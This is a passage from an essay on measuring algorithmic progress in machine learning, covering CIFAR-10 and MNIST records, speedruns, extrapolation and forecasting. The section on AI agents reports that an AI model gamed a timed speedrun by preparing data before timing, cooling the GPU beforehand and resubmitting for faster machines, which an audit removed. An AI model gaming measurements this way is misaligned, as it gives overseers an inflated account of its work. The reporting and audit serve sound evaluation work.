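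The result depends on how long AlexNet was trained and, even more, on the choice of accuracy target. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor from 44 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the measured pace of progress could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one, because an old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may never reach a hard one.

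Hernandez and Brown also count only the final training run. Researchers usually find a better method by training many networks that don't work as well, and cheaper computing lets them try more. Some of the progress that Hernandez and Brown attribute to algorithms therefore depended on the hardware used in that search. The same is true of Jordan's comparison.

### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

On CIFAR-10, contestants have been doing something similar since 2017 in a speedrun, a contest to train a network to a fixed accuracy in the least time. Stanford University started it as part of *DAWNBench*, which took entries until March 2020. The target was 94% accuracy on the test images, which a human labeller had reached in 2011. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that the fast models generalised well, although tuning a network for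 speed might have made it do badly on new images.

DAWNBench let contestants choose their own hardware, so its training times are weak evidence of algorithmic progress. One network took 2 hours 31 minutes to train on a single Nvidia P100 GPU, according to Wccftech, and a team from the teaching and research group fast.ai cut this to 2 minutes 54 seconds, 52 times faster. But fast.ai used eight V100s, a newer and faster GPU. Total GPU time fell from 151 minutes to 23, a factor of 6.5, and some of that came from the better chip.

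The final leaderboard lists two entries from October 2019 by the company Kakao Brain that appear to use the same network. One took 58 seconds on one V100 GPU, and the other took 28 seconds on four. The winner took 10 seconds on eight V100s, or 80 seconds of GPU time, which is more than Kakao Brain's slower entry used.

Later contestants settled on a single Nvidia A100, which makes their times easier to compare. In *hlb-cifar10*, the programmer tysam-code cut the time from about 18.1 seconds to 6.3 and aimed to get below two seconds within two years. Jordan then took the record twice. Hiverge, a company that uses AI to discover algorithms, was the first to get below two seconds. Its founder describes the approach in Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*.

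| Record holder | Time to 94% on one A100 |
|---|---|
| tysam-code, first version | 18.1 s |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 6.3 s |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 s |
| Jordan, with a new optimiser | 2.59 s |
| Hiverge | 1.98 s |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 1.828 s |

The time fell by a factor of ten on the same type of GPU, but not all of that is algorithmic progress. A program can also run faster by keeping the GPU busier while doing exactly the same calculation. Jordan's paper separates the two by adding one change at a time to a standard modern network:

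| Change | Passes through the data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 18.3 s |
| Set the first layer's filters from statistics of the training images | 21 | 8.0 s |
| Start the other layers so that they pass the image on mostly unchanged | 18 | 6.8 s |
| Make larger corrections to certain parameters | 13.5 | 5.1 s |
| Smooth the corrections over several steps | 12 | 4.6 s |
| Average the answers for six shifted or mirrored copies of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 s |
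| Alternate between each training image and its mirror image | 9.9 | 3.83 s |
| Compile the program | 9.9 | 3.29 s |

Jordan invented the alternating mirror images. Researchers normally mirror each training image at random, so in any two consecutive passes the network sees half of the images in the same orientation twice. Jordan's version shows both orientations of every image in each pair of passes, so the network needs fewer passes to learn the same amount.

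All the changes before compilation are algorithmic, and together they make training 4.8 times faster. Averaging over copies of the test images is a slightly doubtful case, because it adds work after training to make up for training less. Without these copies, Jordan's network reaches only 93.2% accuracy. Compilation translates the program into a form that uses the GPU more efficiently, without changing the mathematics, and cuts training time by another 14%. Compiling can take several minutes, which the rules don't count, so it is worthwhile only for someone who wants to train many networks.

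FLOP counts allow the same separation for Jordan's later record. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan, 2024) lists the compiled program at 3.09 seconds instead of 3.29, with the same FLOPs, so the 0.2 seconds probably came from newer software. The 2.59-second record uses Muon, an optimiser (a rule for updating the parameters) now also used in language-model speedruns, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Muon cut the FLOPs by 19% and the time by 16%, so that gain is algorithmic.

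To reach 96% accuracy, the standard way of training a common network called ResNet-18 takes seven minutes and 32.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Jordan's fastest program takes 27.3 seconds and 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. It is 15 times faster but uses only ten times fewer FLOPs. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from using the GPU better, so measuring algorithmic progress by training time would overstate it by half.

### AI agents on the speedrun

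The last record in the table comes from a July 2026 test of whether AI models could do this kind of research. The testers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program. When they started from Jordan's 2.59-second program instead, they cut the measured time by about 23%, but mostly by shortening a training schedule that the testers had padded to make sure the program reached 94%.

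Fable 5 found a real improvement by training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and then on the full 32 by 32 for the rest of the run. A 24-by-24 image has 56% as many pixels as a full-size one, so the early passes take much less compute, and this saving outweighs the slightly longer training that the network then needs. The technique was already common in ImageNet speedruns, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records.

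Fable 5's measured improvement over Hiverge's program was 22%. An audit then removed changes that affected only the measured time, which left 7.6% for the best attempt. For example, Fable 5 had prepared the altered training images before the timing started, and had left the GPU idle for 60 seconds beforehand so that it would cool down and run faster. In other attempts, it resubmitted the same program many times to try to get a faster machine. Even the 7.6% isn't purely algorithmic, because the best program also made better use of the GPU.

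In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents modify Jordan's program for 96% accuracy. They kept the timing outside the code that the agents could edit, so the agents could not change how their programs were timed. The agents ran 97 trials without human help. Four of the trials set a new best time, together reducing it from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, or 4.6%. The agents combined known techniques, such as making parts of the network wider and shallower, and invented nothing fundamentally new. Jordan's unmodified program had taken 27.3 seconds on Jordan's own machine, so changing the computer and the timing procedure made almost as much difference as the agents did.

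## What the curves can say about future progress

### Percentages and logarithms

The same records can show progress slowing down, holding steady or speeding up, depending on the scale. Grace concluded in 2013 that machine learning was making "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy, but warned that progress which slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. Constantin at first thought image recognition was slowing down, because accuracy was rising by fewer points than before, but after switching to the negative logarithm of the error, found upward trends on all six image datasets, some clearly straight lines, with MNIST as a possible exception.

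Three CIFAR-10 records are enough to produce all three patterns. The error was 20.0% in July 2011, 9.5% in December 2012 and 3.5% in February 2015.

| Measure of progress, per year | 2011 to 2012 | 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy gained | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Halvings of the error | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Rise in the number of images per mistake | 3.9 | 8.2 |

Percentage points are the natural scale when every mistake does the same harm. If a post office reads a million digits a day, cutting the error from 20% to 10% saves 100,000 mistakes, while cutting it from 2% to 1% saves only 10,000. But someone who needs many correct answers in a row cares more about how long a classifier can go without a mistake. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of reading 100 digits without a mistake from about 37% to about 61%. Grace similarly noted that one more percentage point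 of accuracy in translation software is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%.

Constantin argued for a logarithmic plot because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a plot of accuracy has to flatten even if researchers keep removing errors as fast as ever. The error of Jordan's CIFAR-10 programs fell roughly as a power of compute, with an exponent b of about 0.135. If compute doubles every d months, such an error halves every d ÷ b months, which gives a straight line on the logarithmic plot. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind landmark AI models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, compute alone would halve the error every 44 months. The CIFAR-10 error halved about every 17 months between 2011 and 2015, so better algorithms probably accounted for much of the improvement, unless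 CIFAR-10 researchers increased their compute much faster than the builders of landmark models did.

Some slowdowns are large enough to show up on any of these scales. Grace collected accuracies for parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), which rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992 but had only reached 93.2% by 2008. The error fell by more than half in three years and then took 16 years to fall by another third, although the figures are not strictly comparable.

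### Extending the curves

If an error rate E₀ halves every h months, then after t months it is

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h), so h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(E₀ ÷ E(t)).

The CIFAR-10 record fell from 20.0% to 3.47% in the 44 months to February 2015, which gives a halving time of 44 × ln 2 ÷ ln(20.0/3.47), or about 17.4 months. Extending that trend 39 months to June 2018 gives a forecast of 3.47 × 2^(−39/17.4), or about 0.7%.

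The best model in the Recht study of June 2018 had an error of 2.9%. Other models may have done better, but a record can only fall, and for networks trained without outside images it was still 1.5% in June 2020. The record in June 2018 was therefore between 1.5% and 2.9%, or two to four times the forecast.

However, the forecast depends heavily on when the data end. The table shows the same formula fitted to four periods, all starting in July 2011, and extended from the last month of each.

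| Last month of data | Record at that point | Halving time | Forecast for June 2018 | Forecast for June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 9.3% | 27 months | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| December 2014 | 6.3% | 25 months | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| February 2015 | 3.5% | 17 months | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| December 2016 | 3.5% | 26 months | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Actual record | | | 1.5–2.9% | 1.5% |

Three of the four forecasts are quite good for 2018 and somewhat too low for 2020. The fourth is bad because it uses data that end just after a sudden drop. Record curves fall in steps, so a period that ends just after a drop gives a faster rate than one that ends just before it or long after it. Someone who has already seen the curve can choose a period to suit almost any argument. The choice of July 2011 is also arbitrary, since that is when EFF's data begin, two years after the release of CIFAR-10.

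On MNIST, the error fell from 0.56% in July 2002 to 0.21% in June 2013, a halving time of nearly eight years. Extending that trend to August 2020 gives 0.11%, or 11 wrong digits. An and colleagues reported nine errors that month. Most of the improvement since 2013 came from selection on the test images, so the close match is weak evidence that such extrapolation works.

An exponential fit also can't hold for long near zero. Some test labels are wrong, so even a classifier that reads every image correctly scores some errors, and the true curve flattens as it approaches that level. Even with perfect labels, there are only 10,000 test images. If the CIFAR-10 error kept halving every 17.4 months, it would fall below one image in 2027, and any forecast beyond that would be meaningless. Douglas and Verstyuk write that modern models already score perfectly on MNIST, but the lowest result in the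 lists and papers described above is An and colleagues' nine errors.

Results on a benchmark can also stop improving because researchers lose interest. The MNIST record stood at 0.21% from June 2013 until May 2018. Over roughly the same period, the best ImageNet error in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook fell from 16.4% to 2.3%. Image recognition was improving quickly, but few people had a reason to work on the 21 test digits that the best MNIST system still got wrong. Grace had a similar problem with benchmarks for staff scheduling, where a flat line usually meant that there were only two results and the later one was worse. A flat curve can mean that the problem got harder or that people stopped trying, and it's hard to tell which without knowing how much work people put into the benchmark.

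### From one benchmark to AI in general

To extend even a good CIFAR-10 forecast to AI in general, a forecaster has to assume that progress on CIFAR-10 isn't unusually fast and that it correlates with progress on abilities people care about.

Measured progress can depend on the choice of test. Grace found that logic solvers improved by 5–15% a year in competitions planned in advance, but significantly faster in surveys that picked their problems afterwards. Grace also expected easily measured skills to improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measure to guide their work. For example, it is easier to test speech recognition in a fixed setting than to measure how many settings it works in, though users care about both. On this view, benchmark curves tend to overstate the progress that matters.

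Error rates have fallen at different speeds on different image benchmarks. The ImageNet error fell from 28.2% in August 2010 to 2.3% in July 2017, a halving time of about 23 months, compared with 17 months for CIFAR-10 and 93 for MNIST. Someone who took MNIST as typical would have expected progress several times slower than someone who took either of the others.

Methods carry over from one benchmark to another better than rates of improvement do. In October 2012, a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest by a margin that surprised the whole field. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun wrote that their method was "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks and a very efficient GPU program. LeCun's group had developed that kind of network for reading digits, so work on digits did lead to a breakthrough elsewhere. But the MNIST curve showed no sign of that breakthrough, since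 the record fell only from 40 errors to 35 between 2003 and 2010.

Muon, the optimiser behind Jordan's 2.59-second CIFAR-10 record, is a more recent example. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which describes a faster way to run Muon, also lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as models trained with the optimiser. The Simons Foundation reports that in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with Muon.

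It isn't clear that Muon came from CIFAR-10, though. METR classes it as an invention of the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for a small language model, where it set a record in October 2024. After the CIFAR-10 paper earlier that year, Jordan had mentioned an unnamed optimiser that worked slightly better than any other on CIFAR-10, and expected it to fail on language models. If this was Muon or an early version of it, it was used on CIFAR-10 first. Either way, developers of large models had better evidence for Muon than a CIFAR-10 record. Jordan reported that it sped up the NanoGPT record by a factor of 1.35 and cut the time to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 13.3 hours to 10.

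Muon was also chosen as an example because it succeeded. Jordan says the research literature is full of optimisers that were said to beat the standard one but that nobody adopted. Several of the other tricks in Jordan's CIFAR-10 program are specific to images. For instance, alternating between an image and its mirror image has no obvious use in training on text. Muon therefore shows that a method from a small contest can matter for large models, but not how often this happens.

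### How forecasters have used benchmark data

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly relied on data other than the MNIST and CIFAR records. Grace's best-known figure is that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware to progress in the areas studied, which would be a third to a half of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this figure, but with low confidence and without updating it for developments since 2013.

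In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, needed a rate of algorithmic progress to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Cotra started from a summary of Grace's rates and from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for compute on ImageNet, then slowed the rate to a halving about every two and a half years. Cotra did this because those results came from narrow tests that many researchers could work on directly, while nobody had yet trained a transformative system, so researchers couldn't tune their methods for it. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 180, and the slower rate cuts it by a factor of 16. Cotra's reason for caution applies even more strongly to MNIST and CIFAR, but the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement.

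MNIST has a more prominent place in a widely shared chart that compares AI with human performance. Douwe Kiela and colleagues published the first version in 2021 and updated it in 2023 at the company Contextual AI. They put the best result in each benchmark's original paper at −1 and human performance at 0, so a result X gets the score

(X − human) ÷ |start − human|.

Suppose MNIST starts at LeNet5's accuracy of 99.18% and humans get 99.8%. The 2010 record of 99.65% then scores −0.15 ÷ 0.62, or about −0.24. The climb from −1 (LeNet5) to 0 (human accuracy) is only 0.62 percentage points, while on a harder benchmark it could be 50 points. The steepness of two lines on the chart is therefore a poor guide to which field gained more accuracy. The human accuracy used for MNIST's zero line is also only an estimate.

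Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) labels its MNIST line "Handwriting recognition", but MNIST contains only single digits, already cropped and centred, so success on it is much narrower than the label suggests. CIFAR isn't in the chart. Contextual AI itself called the 2021 version hopelessly outdated and drew new plots for language models. AI systems had caught up with people on GLUE, a set of language tests, in less than a year.

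Douglas and Verstyuk tried to avoid saturation by combining benchmarks into an index that keeps adding new ones. They used all 8,858 valid combinations of task and dataset in Papers with Code, which presumably include MNIST and CIFAR, since both were on the site, though they don't name either. For image classification alone, they used ImageNet. For each new record, they calculated the proportional improvement over the old one, gave more weight to benchmarks with more results, and adjusted for how many benchmarks had appeared in the past year. Their index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten years.

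The index also depends on the choice of scale. Douglas and Verstyuk calculate the improvement in accuracy on benchmarks that report accuracy, and in error on those that report error. If the CIFAR-10 record goes from 96.5% to 98.5% accuracy, that counts as an improvement of 2%. If Papers with Code lists the same results as errors of 3.5% and 1.5%, it counts as 57%. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which measure each leaderboard uses, and also on how quickly people invent benchmarks and add them to the site. Douglas and Verstyuk expected to continue the index indefinitely, but Meta closed Papers with Code six months after their paper came out.

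A forecasting contest in August 2021 tested more directly whether progress on CIFAR-10 could be predicted. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had forecasters predict the best results on four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each. Ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy was by then too high to be interesting, so the contest used accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

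| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast, and the shortfall was slight. The CIFAR-10 and video results were within the forecasters' 90% ranges, but the other two were above theirs. The forecasters were far too pessimistic about mathematics, where the best accuracy was only 6.9% when the contest began. Someone who based their expectations for AI on the CIFAR-10 result would have missed the much larger change in language models.

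The following year's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), graded forecasts only for MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt had also made personal forecasts for these two, and both results fell comfortably within the expected range. Steinhardt made these forecasts partly by listing specific sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimating how much each would add. Two forecasts don't prove much, but this method at least gives a reason for the expected improvement, which extending a trend line does not.

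### Language-model speedruns

By 2026, researchers who wanted a public record of algorithmic progress were more likely to look at the NanoGPT speedrun than at MNIST or CIFAR. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until it predicts held-out web text to a fixed standard. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The contest fixes the hardware and the target, as the later CIFAR-10 speedruns did.

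Extrapolating from the training-time record is still unsafe. Training became 31 times faster in 22 months, or about 6.5 times faster per year, but METR found that much of the gain came from catching up with known methods. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by only 1.6. By August 2026 the record was 1.23 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation. That was 14% less than in March, but at the earlier average pace the time would have fallen by more than half.

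The rate is much slower when measured over a longer period. METR cites two analyses that start from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, and both find that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. It therefore halved about every 16 to 18 months, close to the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet. The agreement between images and text is encouraging, since neither figure depends on how close an error rate is to zero. But both come from models that are small by current standards, and METR warns that tricks that only work at small scale probably won't help with the largest models.

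The contest also offers some evidence on whether AI can continue this progress. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human ones. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the speedrun for about 10,000 runs, found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.
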